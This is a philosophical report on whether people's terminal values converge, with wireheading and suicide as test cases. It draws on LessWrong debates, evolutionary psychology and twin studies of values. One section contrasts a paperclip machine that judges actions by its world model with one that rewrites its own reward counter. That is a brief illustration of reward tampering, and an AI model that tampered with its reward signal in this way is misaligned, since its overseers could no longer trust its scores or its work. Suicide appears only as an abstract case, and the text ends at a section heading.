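# Whether terminal values converge on a single verdict or vary from person to person

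## The dispute and the terms it needs

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, such as their own happiness or their child's life. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people's terminal values are ultimately the same. If they are, two people who reason in the same way from true beliefs should agree about what to do in the same circumstances, and if they disagree, at least one has made a mistake. If their terminal values differ, each may be right about what they themselves should do. The question matters most for choices that mainly concern the person making them, such as suicide. Another example is wireheading, the direct stimulation of one's own brain to produce permanent pleasure, which so far appears mostly in thought experiments.

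### An argument for wireheading

In June 2011 a member of LessWrong, a web forum about rationality, asked why anyone would refuse wireheading in the strict sense, where a device finds all the reward circuits in the brain and stimulates them directly. The questioner had collected the usual objections and thought them weak. As far as the questioner could tell from introspection, wanting something meant expecting a reward from it, and if getting it brought no reward, the natural conclusion was that the expectation had been wrong.

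Some members replied that a wirehead is as good as dead, because he would no longer act on the world or care about anything he used to care about. Others said they knew people who would accept wireheading at once. One member argued that people probably just have different values here, as they do about suicide, which seems a good idea to some and horrifies most.

A defender of wireheading resisted this last answer. People also disagree about evolution, and there one side is wrong. When another member objected that evolution is a matter of fact and preferences are not, the defender gave two reasons for expecting no rational disagreement among humans: all humans have the same decision procedure, and their terminal values are simple and more or less built in. Deep differences between people were an explanation of last resort. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

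1. All humans get from their values and beliefs to their choices by the same decision procedure.
2. Human terminal values are simple and essentially built in.
3. Values of that sort are the same in every human.
4. What they come down to is reward, in the sense of any enjoyable feeling.
5. Wireheading would give a person more reward than any other life open to him.
6. A person should do whatever the shared procedure selects, given his terminal values and true beliefs.
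7. Therefore every human who had the chance should wirehead, and anyone who refuses is mistaken about the facts, about his own values or in his reasoning.

The defender argued explicitly for the shared procedure and for simple, built-in values. The claim about reward came up elsewhere in the same discussion. The step from "built in" to "the same in everyone" went unstated. It needs separate support, because built-in traits such as eye colour can vary from person to person.

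The argument is conditional. The defender claimed that if an agent has these values and this procedure, it should wirehead, and that humans are such agents. This was offered as a factual claim, like the claim that humans evolved. The defender did not claim that every possible mind should wirehead, or that humans ought to acquire values that wireheading would satisfy. An opponent therefore cannot refute the argument by pointing out that an alien mind, such as a machine that cares only about making paperclips, would refuse. The opponent has to dispute the description of humans. Saying "I just don't want to" does not refute the argument by itself either, because the defender expects people to misjudge what their own values imply. But what people say they want is still evidence of what they value, and a defender of wireheading has to explain it away.

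Some people deny that there is anything to misjudge. In *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, a 2010 post on the same forum, Kaj Sotala argues that a person who refuses something, tries it and then wants it has not discovered an earlier mistake, because the experience has changed his brain and his preferences with it. Sotala's example is "anti-wireheading", in which a person is rewired to feel excruciating pain and to do everything he can to stay in that state. His later wish to continue would not make his earlier refusal an error.

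The example is a good argument against treating a later wish as proof of an earlier mistake, but the general thesis is harder to defend. One commenter described a man who refuses sushi, tries it under pressure from a friend, and likes it from then on. We would ordinarily say he was mistaken. Another commenter replied that the man had wrongly expected to dislike sushi, whereas someone who refuses wireheading may correctly expect to enjoy it immensely and still refuse. Sotala accepted that people can be wrong about what they will like. So some refusals are based on a mistake, and the dispute is over whether every refusal of wireheading is.

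### Terminal values, procedures and verdicts

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* introduces its subject with a trip to buy chocolate. Someone puts his car keys in his pocket so he can drive to a supermarket that has chocolate. Then he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, and he takes the keys out again because he no longer has a reason to drive. The keys and the drive had only *instrumental value* for him, meaning that he valued them because they led to something else he valued.

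A *terminal value*, which philosophers also call a final or intrinsic value, is something a person values for its own sake rather than for a further result. A man who gives his sister penicillin for her pneumonia wants the penicillin because he expects it to cure her. If he came to believe that it would kill her, he would fight to keep it from her. But he values her life for its own sake. Other values can still outweigh a terminal value. If saving his sister would destroy the Earth, he would let her die, but he would still value her life for its own sake.

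People cannot tell which of their values are terminal just by looking inward. The word "want" covers both the penicillin and the sister's life. "Reducing crime" sounds like an end in itself until someone asks why crime is bad, and the answer involves human lives and happiness. Freedom may be a terminal value for one person and a means to something else for another. Yudkowsky describes sorting them out as an error-prone sort of archaeology. This difficulty affects both sides of the dispute, because both make claims about values that people may have misidentified in themselves.

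A *decision procedure* is the rule by which an agent gets from values and beliefs to a choice. "Take the cheapest flight that lands before noon" is a modest one. The standard theoretical example is to maximise expected utility, and it requires a *utility function*, a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

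where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the act, and U(*o*) is its utility. Suppose the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and that she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. Giving the penicillin then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, withholding it has 0.3, and the procedure selects the penicillin.

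The numbers in a utility function only represent preferences. A person who likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than water might have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or equivalently 30, 20 and 10. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes none of his choices. His choices can change if the relative spacing changes. With 3, 2 and 1 he is indifferent between coffee and a coin toss for tea or water, but with 3, 2.5 and 1 he prefers the coffee. Commenters under Sotala's post concluded that no outcome has positive or negative utility in itself, and that comparing one person's utilities with another's requires further assumptions. One of them doubted that humans have utility functions at all, except perhaps as a summary of what they would prefer on reflection. That caution is reasonable and applies to everything either side says about a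 person's utility function.

An agent assigns utility to outcomes, and those outcomes can lie outside its own head. Yudkowsky uses this point against an imagined philosopher who holds that a mother helps her son only for the pleasure of believing that he is well. If she dies pushing him out of the path of a truck, she will have no pleasant belief afterwards. If the philosopher replies that the decision must have felt important to her, he is describing the strength of her motive rather than the outcome she values. She has to picture her son alive in order to save him, but she wants him to be alive, and the picture alone would not give her that. The example shows that an agent can have terminal values about the outside world. It does not settle whether humans generally do, and the 2011 argument's claim that everything comes down to reward implies that they do not.

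A *verdict* is an answer to whether a given agent should perform a given act, all things considered. "Maria should turn down the job in Oslo because her father is ill, even though the pay is good" is a verdict, but "Good pay matters" is not, because it leaves open whether she should take the job.

### Wireheading

Wireheading means producing reward or pleasure directly in one's own brain, without the events that normally cause it. AISafety.info's *what is wireheading* compares it to reaching into an agent's head and turning up a counter that registers its satisfaction, while its goals remain unachieved. A drug that gave a person the pleasure of having finished a marathon, without the running, would come close. The practice originated in a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) describes how a rat in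 the experiment pushed a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain.

A similar case is Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, an imagined device that gives its user any experiences he likes while he floats in a tank. Because it supplies a convincing world as well as pleasure, a person might consistently accept it and refuse pleasure alone, or the reverse.

*Are wireheads happy?* explains that neuroscientists have begun to separate two parts of reward, wanting and liking. The two usually go together, but an animal that will do anything to get the current back may not be enjoying it. Sotala held that the famous rats were stimulating a system for seeking things out, not a pleasure centre. On his account, wireheading could make a person crave more without enjoying any of it, or enjoy every minute and still want it to stop. Refusing the first kind of device would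 be little evidence about whether people value pleasure above all else. The dispute is interesting only if the device delivers real and lasting enjoyment, so that is the kind of wireheading in question.

### Why self-directed acts are the test case

A *self-directed act* is one that mainly affects the person who performs it, such as getting a tattoo or climbing a mountain alone. Most moral disputes are not about such acts. When two people argue over a ban on guns, one may believe that it would reduce crime and the other that it would increase it. Both think crime is bad, so better evidence could in principle end the argument. Even when people want different things, harm to others often settles the dispute. If a man loves to play the drums at three in the morning, his neighbours' need for sleep is enough reason to tell him to stop, whatever his terminal values are.

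Self-directed acts mostly lack this way out. Once the facts about the act are clear, the two views disagree about its effect on the person and how much he values that effect. This is why wireheading and suicide are of interest. People don't share a view of either in the way they share a dislike of crime.

No act affects only the person who does it. One participant in the 2011 discussion objected that a wirehead uses up resources and creates nothing for anyone else, and a suicide usually leaves behind people who grieve. These objections are serious in practice, but to isolate the question about values, one can suppose that the person has no dependants and has paid for the equipment himself. Any remaining disagreement about what he should do is then not due to harm to others.

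The verdict on a choice is also separate from the question of whether others may interfere with it. A commenter under Sotala's post thought that someone who chose wireheading would miss a great deal that life has to offer, but that this gave nobody the right to unwirehead him by force. Conversely, someone who thinks that values differ may favour a delay before an irreversible act, in case the person has misjudged his situation.

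### Three claims about agreement

The view that there is one right answer for everybody can mean at least three things.

- *Sameness*: everyone has the same terminal values now.
- *Convergence*: everyone would have the same terminal values once their errors were removed.
- *Single verdict*: for any given act, one verdict holds for everyone in the same circumstances.

Terminal values might converge for all rational agents or only for humans, so any claim of convergence needs a stated scope. Such a claim also relies on *idealisation*, which means imagining what an agent would want if it had full information and reasoned flawlessly.

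None of the three claims follows from another without further assumptions. People could differ now and still converge if their differences rest on mistakes. They could also agree now and diverge later. Suppose everyone in a village values a grove for its own sake, but only because they all believe a god lives there. If they lost that belief, some might still value the grove and others might lose interest.

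A single verdict does not require shared values. A man who cares only about pleasure and a woman who cares only about her scientific work should both have an infected tooth treated. Some philosophers would go further and say that an act can be wrong for a person whatever he wants. If so, one verdict could hold for everyone even if their values never converged. Conversely, shared terminal values yield a single verdict only if people also share a decision procedure and have the same facts, and if "the same circumstances" includes their bodies and temperaments. Two people who both want only their own enjoyment will rightly disagree about a sailing holiday if one of them gets seasick.

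The defender of wireheading claimed that humans are the same and use a common procedure, and inferred that they would reach a single verdict. Someone who thinks that values vary has to reject some step of that argument, but only needs to claim that, free of error, some people would place a terminal value on something that wireheading destroys and others would not.

This report first covers whether a shared decision procedure implies shared values, whether human terminal values are simple and fixed, and whether people would come to agree given full information, sound reasoning and long reflection. It then describes a way to tell a clash of terminal values from other disagreements, with wireheading and then suicide as test cases.

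## Whether a shared decision procedure means shared values

The defender of wireheading in the 2011 discussion expected humans to agree partly because they all have the same decision procedure. Whether this is a good reason depends on what "procedure" means. Two agents can share a rule for choosing, such as maximising expected utility, and still want different things. But if the procedure is the whole evolved mind, including whatever makes people want what they want, then the claim that humans share it is a biological one with a serious argument behind it.

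### The same rule with different values

The standard justification for maximising expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between gambles, and it has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
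- *Continuity*: if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- *Independence*: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers, for example, a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms of expected utility theory acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The axioms restrict how preferences relate to each other, but not what they are about. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea violates transitivity. But a person can prefer a day of toothache to a day at the beach without violating any axiom, as long as their other preferences fit with this one. Some philosophers think certain aims are also irrational in themselves, but they need premises beyond the axioms to show it.

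In the 2011 thread *Why No Wireheading?*, one commenter described how the rule works in a paperclip maximiser. The machine lists the actions open to it, uses its model of the world to estimate how many paperclips each would produce, and takes the action with the highest estimate. No step depends on why paperclips are valuable. An engineer could change "paperclips" to "pencils" in the second step and leave the rest of the procedure as it was.

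The commenter argued that the machine's goal is not a high number, even though its last step compares only numbers. If the machine could overwrite its model to show an astronomical number of expected paperclips, it would evaluate that action with its current model, which predicts that changing a figure will not produce any paperclips. It would therefore have no reason to do it. Humans may still turn out to value reward above everything else, but that would be a fact about their utility functions, not a consequence of their choosing whatever scores highest.

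An invented example shows how small a difference in values can separate two agents who follow the same rule. Suppose each agent scores a life by its pleasure and by its contact with reality, meaning how far the person's beliefs about his life are true and his actions affect the world:

score = *w* × pleasure + (1 − *w*) × contact with reality.

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. A life in a pleasure machine has 100 points of pleasure and no contact with reality. An ordinary life has 40 points of pleasure and 80 of contact. The machine wins when

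100*w* > 40*w* + 80(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to 140*w* > 80, or *w* > 4/7, about 0.57.

| Weight on pleasure (*w*) | Score of the machine | Score of ordinary life | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 60 | decline |
| 0.55 | 55 | 58 | decline |
| 0.60 | 60 | 56 | accept |
| 0.65 | 65 | 54 | accept |

All four agents use the same formula, know the same facts, make no mistakes in arithmetic and have the same two terminal values. The agents at 0.55 and 0.60 would agree about most things. Both would decline a machine that gave only 60 points of pleasure and accept one that gave 200. They disagree only about machines in between. The defender therefore needs humans to value the same things and, at least when the choice is close, to give them nearly the same weight.

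The example also partly supports the defender. Under a simple weighted sum, anyone who gives pleasure any weight at all will choose the machine if it provides enough pleasure. At 1,000 points of pleasure, a weight of 0.08 is enough. Someone who values pleasure but would refuse any machine, however pleasant, must have a different kind of utility function, which the axioms also allow. For example, pleasure might stop adding to the score after 100 points.

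One participant in the 2011 thread suspected that the whole dispute was of this kind. The questioner could not explain why wireheading counted as a win, and the participant could not explain why it did not, at least in the language of rationality.

The defender might reply that the weights are part of the procedure. Some rules do have values built into them. Two people who always take the cheapest flight that lands before noon both care about price and about arriving early. But if the human decision procedure includes the human weights, then saying that all humans have the same procedure already assumes that they have the same values, so it can't be a reason to believe that they do. The claim that humans share values needs separate evidence, and the best-developed case for it comes from evolutionary biology.

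### The argument from psychological unity

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argue that human minds share the same basic design, even though everyone except identical twins has a unique set of genes. Their argument concerns complex adaptations, which are features with many interlocking parts that natural selection built because they helped our ancestors reproduce. The eye is one, and Tooby and Cosmides think the mind contains many more.

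Men and women both carry almost all the genes for male and female organs, and a gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between the two designs. In alligators, the temperature of the egg acts as the switch. A complex adaptation needs hundreds or thousands of genes, and a parent passes on a random half of his or her genes to each child. If each sex carried only the genes for its own organs, children would not inherit a complete set of either. So nearly every member of a species with two complex designs carries the instructions for both.

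Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, considers an adaptation that needs six genes. If each gene is present independently in 10 per cent of the population, only one individual in a million has all six, so the genes are rarely useful and selection hardly favours them. If each is present in 99 per cent, about 94 per cent of individuals have the full set. A gene that depends on another therefore gains little until the other is common, and complex machinery builds up one nearly universal gene at a time. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein's brain must have had almost the same design as a village idiot's. He allows one exception, for emotional differences between the sexes where selection has pulled them in opposite directions. As evidence for the general rule, he notes that people in every known culture show joy, fear and anger with the same facial expressions.

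Commenters thought he had overstated the case. One pointed out that a gene can spread even if only 20 per cent of the population has the gene it depends on, provided it does no harm in the others. Selection in its favour is then a fifth as strong, but that may be enough. Selection can also maintain several variants of a gene when each is an advantage only while it is rare. Tooby and Cosmides accept that this happens, and think it could in principle maintain different personality types. But to establish that extraverts and introverts are such types, a researcher would have to show that each is a coordinated strategy, that each does better when it is rarer, and that the resulting balance matches the proportions we find. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that had passed these tests.

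The objections make "universal" too strong a word, but they give no reason to expect two complex, unrelated systems of motivation in the human population. Defenders of wireheading are right, at least, that it would be surprising if some healthy people had no reward system or felt no pull toward pleasure at all.

But the same reasoning applies to any other complex mechanism behind human motives, including whatever makes parents care about their children. Tooby and Cosmides hold that the mind must contain many specialised mechanisms, because our ancestors had many different problems to solve and no all-purpose mechanism could have handled them. Such a mind is hard to reconcile with the defender's other premise, that human terminal values are simple.

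### Presuming that one side is in error

In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky draws on this biology to answer an objection from the philosopher Richard Chappell. If Bob says abortion is wrong and means that his own moral norms prohibit it, then Sally, who thinks abortion is permissible, does not seem to contradict him, since she can agree that his norms prohibit it.

Yudkowsky replies that Bob can be wrong about his own norms. He compares a person's morality to a short computer program with an enormously long output. Bob has the program but has not seen all of its output. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel, his idea of a person may depend on a confusion about consciousness, and his religious upbringing may still influence his judgement after he has decided that it should not. Sally can therefore tell him that he has made a mistake by standards they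 both hold.

This works only if Sally and Bob, the speakers in Yudkowsky's imaginary conversation, hold the same standards. They admit that they may not, since neither can fully inspect their own moral standards. They agree to assume they are asking the same question until someone proves otherwise. The alternative is to treat them like a machine that maximises paperclips and a machine that maximises pencils, which have no disagreement to resolve because they are built to do different things. Yudkowsky thinks this is an extreme thing to say about a person, and that people should not say it just because they dislike someone's arguments.

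This presumption is a sensible rule for conducting arguments, because people who decide early on that their values differ stop looking for mistakes, and there are often some to find. But it does not show that values are the same, and evidence can overturn it. When a commenter asked Yudkowsky how sure he was that most human moral disagreements come from missing information, poor reasoning or defects, he answered that he did not claim to be sure at all.

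Yudkowsky's hardest case is the psychopath, who does not care about other people. He argues that even a psychopath shares our moral standards if, fully informed, the psychopath would choose to take a pill that made him care. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill himself if he learned that his ability to care was damaged. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky would want the pill only because he already cares about others. Yudkowsky replied that he had said "damaged", not "missing", and that he would want to remain close to the rest of humanity.

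Another commenter asked whether he would also take a pill that made him care less, if he learned that he cared more than other people do. If closeness to humanity is the reason for taking the first pill, it is also a reason for taking the second. Someone who would take only the first is moved by his concern for others, which a complete psychopath lacks. The pill test therefore shows whether a person's present values favour the change, but not that everyone's do. Yudkowsky accepted that some psychopaths might refuse the pill no matter what they were told.

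A third objection bears most directly on wireheading. A commenter asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay person that, if fully informed, they would take a pill to change their orientation. He replied that he expects people to share the values "we would intervene to enforce against others", and that these do not include sexual orientation or a taste for pepperoni pizza. On this account, people can want different things for themselves without either being wrong. The presumption of error was meant for questions like abortion, where each side thinks the answer binds everyone. It doesn't help the defender on wireheading if what a person does with his own brain is his own business. Suicide is a less clear case, because many people think they should intervene to prevent it.

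### One design with different settings

The first commenter under *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* argued that what all humans share cannot settle a dispute between them. Humans may be almost identical compared with all possible minds, but they still differ a great deal by human standards. If a moral view were really contrary to human nature, the commenter argued, no human could hold it.

Tooby and Cosmides explain how people can differ so much while sharing a design. If all humans have the same complex mechanism for regulating aggression, but genetic differences affect how much provocation sets it off, some people will become aggressive more easily than others and may pass this trait on to their children. In the same way, one person may develop a fear of snakes and another may not, after exactly the same experiences. Both have the mechanism for fearing snakes, but the second needs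 a stronger trigger and so can appear to lack it. The argument about scrambled genes does not rule out such differences, because a single gene can raise or lower a threshold, without a large set of genes having to stay together.

The weight *w* in the pleasure machine example could easily be a setting of this kind. Two people could have the same systems for enjoying things and for tracking reality, and differ only in how strongly each system affects their choices.

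Tooby and Cosmides also expect people to vary least in the things that most affect reproduction, because selection makes people alike in those. So people differ more in the colour of hat they like, or in their beliefs about gods, than in their desire to keep breathing or to avoid pain. The attraction of pleasure is presumably one of the more uniform things about us, which helps the defender. But our ancestors seldom had to choose between pleasure and reality, since the way to enjoy a meal was to find food. Selection therefore had few occasions to fix how much reality a person should give up for more pleasure, which makes variation in that trade-off plausible but does not demonstrate it.

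Experience can change the settings too. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that the mind uses early childhood as a sample of the world it will live in. A child whose family treats him violently has probably been born into a society where violence is useful, so the mechanism for aggression adjusts, perhaps for life. They think this may be why abused children are more often aggressive as adults.

A commenter under *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* gave an extreme example of this idea, a "something maximizer". The machine waits until someone gives it an object, then makes as many copies of that object as it can. If one machine receives a paperclip and another a pencil, they will have different goals despite identical hardware, and there is no error to remove from either. It is also unclear what such a machine would want after ideal reflection, because the answer depends on what it received first.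 The commenter suspected that human morality has similar blank spaces, which experience fills in more or less permanently. For example, two people who grew up in different cultures may both value honour and life but disagree about whether it is better to die with honour or to live in disgrace.

A shared description of two agents' values doesn't help reach a single verdict if those values lead the agents to different acts. The two machines, for example, could be said to share one terminal value, making copies of whatever they were given first, but one still makes paperclips and the other pencils.

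The defender can fairly answer that humans do not start out blank. Evolution might have set reward as the human goal before birth. The something maximiser shows that identical machinery can acquire different goals, but we need evidence about people to know whether ours does.

### Surveys and twin studies of values

Psychologists have asked people in many countries what is important to them. The most widely used model, developed by Shalom Schwartz, distinguishes ten basic values, including benevolence, security, power and hedonism. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values near each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. People who value conformity strongly, for instance, tend to care less about deciding things for themselves. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, report that studies have found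 this pattern across countries, languages and age groups, but that individuals differ substantially in which values they put first.

Their own study shows both things. They gave 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, and the twins' parents, a questionnaire that described people with various aims. One of these people, for example, looks for every chance to have fun and thinks it important to do pleasurable things. Respondents rated how much each person was like them on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers then subtracted each respondent's average rating from their scores, so a positive score meant that a value mattered more than average to that respondent.

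As in earlier studies, parents and children put benevolence at or near the top and power at the bottom. But individuals can still differ a lot when group averages fall in the same order. Among the mothers, hedonism had an average score of −0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.74, and security had an average of 0.57. A mother one standard deviation above the average for hedonism therefore cared about pleasure as much as the average mother cared about security. The children's average for hedonism was about 0.8, roughly a point higher than their parents'. Some of that difference may come from children having a different idea of fun, but the gap is hard to reconcile with the view that a common human design fixes everyone's priorities.

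*Values in Middle Childhood* (Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, 2015) describes an analysis of 127 samples from 70 countries. Women gave more importance than men to the welfare of others, and men gave more to power and achievement. These differences were small but consistent across countries.

Twin studies estimate where the differences between individuals come from. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra similarity between identical twins should be genetic. Suppose, using invented figures, that scores for some value correlate at 0.45 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins. Doubling the gap of 0.20 gives a *heritability* of 40 per cent, which is the share of the variation between people that genetic differences account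 for. Subtracting this from the identical twins' correlation leaves 5 per cent for shared surroundings. The other 55 per cent comes from experiences the twins do not share and from measurement error.

Uzefovsky and colleagues studied 174 pairs of seven-year-old Jewish Israeli twins. Each child sorted 20 cartoons of a character doing things such as helping others, from most to least important. Only two cartoons could go in the top group, so the children could not call everything very important. The researchers grouped the values into four broad kinds and estimated how much genes and environment contributed to the differences between children in each.

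| Kind of value | Genetic differences | Shared surroundings | Unshared experience and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| Power and achievement | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Tradition, security and conformity | 31% | 0% | 69% |
| Openness to change | 0% | 19% | 81% |

Other studies also find a genetic contribution, though its size varies widely. Knafo and Spinath's *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values* estimated heritabilities of 28 to 55 per cent in 271 German twin pairs aged 7 to 11. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all the published twin studies of values, found heritabilities between 24.5 and 85.7 per cent. That range covers only the statistically significant estimates, so it probably makes the genetic contribution look more consistent than it is. Shared family surroundings generally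 had a weaker effect, while unshared experience contributed to every value. Kandler and colleagues likewise concluded that children resemble their parents in values mainly because of shared genes, and that most of the variation comes from influences family members do not share.

Some of the evidence is genetic. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) calculated a score from the genetic variants associated with neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions. The score's association with people's priorities rose and fell smoothly around Schwartz's circle of values. We would expect this pattern if an inherited difference in temperament shifted a whole set of priorities together.

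Heritability measures how much of the difference between people is genetic, so a trait that everyone has, such as having two legs (Tooby and Cosmides's example), can be entirely genetic and have a heritability of zero. The same would be true of values if evolution had given everyone exactly the same ones. The twin studies therefore count against inferring that built-in values are the same in everyone. To the extent that people's reported priorities are built in, some of what is built in differs from person to person.

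The defender can still accept all these findings, because the questionnaires do not separate terminal values from instrumental ones. Tooby and Cosmides point out that people could all follow the rule "be aggressive when it is likely to work" and still differ in how aggressive they are, since aggression works more often for the strong. Strength is partly inherited, so aggressiveness would appear to be inherited too. Similarly, a strong man might say that power is important to him and a weak man might say it is not, even though both want it only for what it brings, because only the strong man expects to get it.

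People may also enjoy different things. Uzefovsky and colleagues suggest that those who rate excitement highly may have an inborn need for more stimulation. A man who finds danger thrilling and a man who finds it sickening would rate the importance of adventure differently, even if both cared only about how they felt. Both would have the same reason to accept a machine that gave them whatever feelings they liked best.

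## Whether terminal values are simple and fixed

The defender of wireheading also called human terminal values simple and "essentially hard-coded". These are separate claims. Values are simple if they have few parts, so an agent that cares only about its own enjoyment has simpler values than one that also cares about its children and its reputation. Values are fixed if nothing that happens to the agent changes them. An agent could care about only one thing at a time but switch to a different one every year, or it could care about the same fifty things forever, so each claim needs its own argument.

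### What evolution could have built

The defender admitted that terminal values might not be simple and built in, but could not see how evolution would have produced any other kind. If an animal's values were volatile, something in its surroundings could make it pursue a goal that does nothing for its survival. Complicated values also need complicated machinery. To value justice, for example, a brain must be able to represent justice and estimate how much of it each action would bring about, while learning to repeat whatever felt good takes much less machinery.

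Another participant answered that humans are easy to hijack. They readily adopt ideas that reduce the number of descendants they leave, as when they take a vow of celibacy. Since this openness to ideas evolved, it presumably helped our ancestors on balance. It also weakens the point about machinery, because people who can absorb almost any idea need no special circuit for valuing distant things. They only have to become convinced that they ought to care about such things.

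The defender could reply that ideas motivate people through reward. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, observes in an essay on wireheading (2014) that people who expect to go to heaven are rewarded by the belief itself. That might explain the monk, but an atheist who knowingly dies for a revolution is harder to explain, unless his pride beforehand is enough of a reward.

The worry about hijacking is also a reason to doubt that reward is a goal. An animal that seeks only reward will accept anything that produces it, including a drug or an electrode. As Tomasik points out, an animal that spends its time on a drug leaves fewer offspring, so where the drug is common, selection favours animals that find it less rewarding. Our ancestors had no electrodes, so selection could not have favoured resistance to wireheading. That may be why wireheading would work on us, but it does not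 make reward our only goal.

Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) gives a more general reply. Natural selection has a single criterion, success in passing on genes, but early animals could not have been guided by a single matching desire. An animal with only that desire would eat because it had worked out that food helps it reproduce, and it would have no interest in sex with contraception. To act on that desire, it would have to understand how its behaviour affected its reproduction, and biologists worked out much of this only in the last century. No early brain could foresee that eating fat in autumn would help it survive the winter and mate in spring.

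Selection worked instead with rewards that came soon after the behaviour. Animals came to find it rewarding to eat fat, build nests, chase off rivals, help their siblings and have sex. When human ancestors began to plan ahead, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. Replacing these drives with one explicit goal would have meant redesigning the brain all at once, which selection cannot do. In Yudkowsky's phrase, the single criterion of reproductive success splintered into "a thousand shards of desire". People now enjoy chocolate and recordings of Bach whether or not these help them reproduce.

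The essay shows that evolution need not reach the design an engineer would find simplest. But someone who thinks terminal values are simple can accept nearly all of it, because many drives amount to many terminal values only if they don't all serve one thing the person wants. People may pursue food, status and their siblings' welfare only for the enjoyment, just as a man with six jobs may work at all of them only for the money.

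### Two designs for a paperclip machine

The defender argued for such a quantity by comparing two machines. One is the paperclip maximiser described earlier, which relies on its model of the world. The other responds only to its own counter, as a thermostat responds to its thermometer reading. Suppose each can either run a factory for the day, which makes 50 paperclips, or rewrite its counter to show a million.

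| Machine | What it compares | Running the factory | Rewriting the counter | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-driven | Paperclips made | 50 | 0 | run the factory |
| Counter-driven | Reading on the counter | 50 | 1,000,000 | rewrite the counter |

Tomasik suggests the difference is that the first machine evaluates an action by the standards it has before acting, while the second evaluates it by the score it will register afterwards. The second machine therefore gains by changing how the score is produced.

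The defender thought that humans resemble the counter-driven machine because that design takes fewer resources to build. An opponent argued that any one mind is a tiny part of the world, so most possible minds would care mainly about things outside themselves, and we should assume humans do too until someone gives evidence against it. The defender replied that human minds descend from animals that learn by reward, so they are not a random sample of possible minds. This reply seems right, because the ancestry of humans is better evidence about them than a count of possible minds.

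That ancestry includes more than reward learning, however. In Tomasik's reconstruction, reflexes came first, followed by reinforcement learning, which lets a crayfish learn to avoid the part of its tank where it gets shocks. Some animals then developed beliefs about how the world works. In species that raise their young, selection could favour parents who cared about more than their own rewards. Tomasik imagines a parent who gives a weight of 1 to her own happiness and 0.5 to the happiness of each of her two children. A mother who valued only her own peace of mind could get it by walking out of earshot of a crying baby, which would make her less likely to pass on her genes. The benefit of caring about the baby itself would outweigh the burden of a more complex motivational system. Tomasik calls his argument speculative, and it describes only how complicated values could have evolved, but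 it does supply the realistic mechanism the defender had asked for.

The opponent also argued that an agent unable to tell a reading from the thing it measures would be incapable of abstract thought, and that people plainly can tell the two apart. The defender answered that recognizing a distinction does not mean caring about it, giving the example of hundreds of fixed-width typefaces that the defender could tell apart, none of which was a terminal value. This is a fair answer. Being able to distinguish paperclips from a count of paperclips allows humans to resemble the first machine, but they might still resemble the second.

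### Invented reasons

If people are after reward, most of them are wrong about themselves, since they say they care about other things and many say they would refuse to wirehead. The defender explained this by confabulation, in which a person invents a reason for something he did and sincerely believes it. The clearest examples come from patients who have had surgery to cut the main connection between the halves of the brain. If an experimenter shows an instruction only to the half that cannot speak, the patient may carry it out and then give a plausible but false explanation, because the half that speaks did not see the instruction.

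The defender reported that in everyday life, too, an intention would appear from nowhere and a reason for it would follow a moment later. A student who watches cat videos all day may say that he wanted to study but somehow could not stop, when he was really avoiding boredom. On this view, the brain's reward-seeking parts are too simple to understand wireheading, and the part that speaks makes up objections to it. Researchers already know that people learn from reward and misreport their motives, so the theory does not need a further system for valuing distant things.

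Philosophers have long discussed a similar argument for *psychological hedonism*, the claim that only pleasure and pain motivate us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes this from *ethical hedonism*, the claim that only pleasure has value and only pain has disvalue. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, held both. The argument is that people sometimes act for pleasure, every other action can be explained the same way, and one explanation is better than many, so we should accept that people always act for pleasure. As the entry notes, an explanation can be unified and still lack other virtues. A theory that explains a soldier's courage and his cowardice equally well, by saying that he did what he found more pleasant, would not have predicted either.

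People do confabulate reasons for what they do, but this doesn't show that they act for pleasure rather than from other motives. A man may be inventing a reason when he says he went home to see his daughter, but also when he says he went home because he would enjoy it. The questioner in the 2011 thread relied on introspection too, for the view that all wanting is about reward. Opponents of this view also pointed out that people sometimes pursue things that have never made them happy. Anyone who explains this by reward has to treat each case as a bad forecast, even when the person has made the same forecast many times and should know better.

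### Hedonism as a theory of what is valuable

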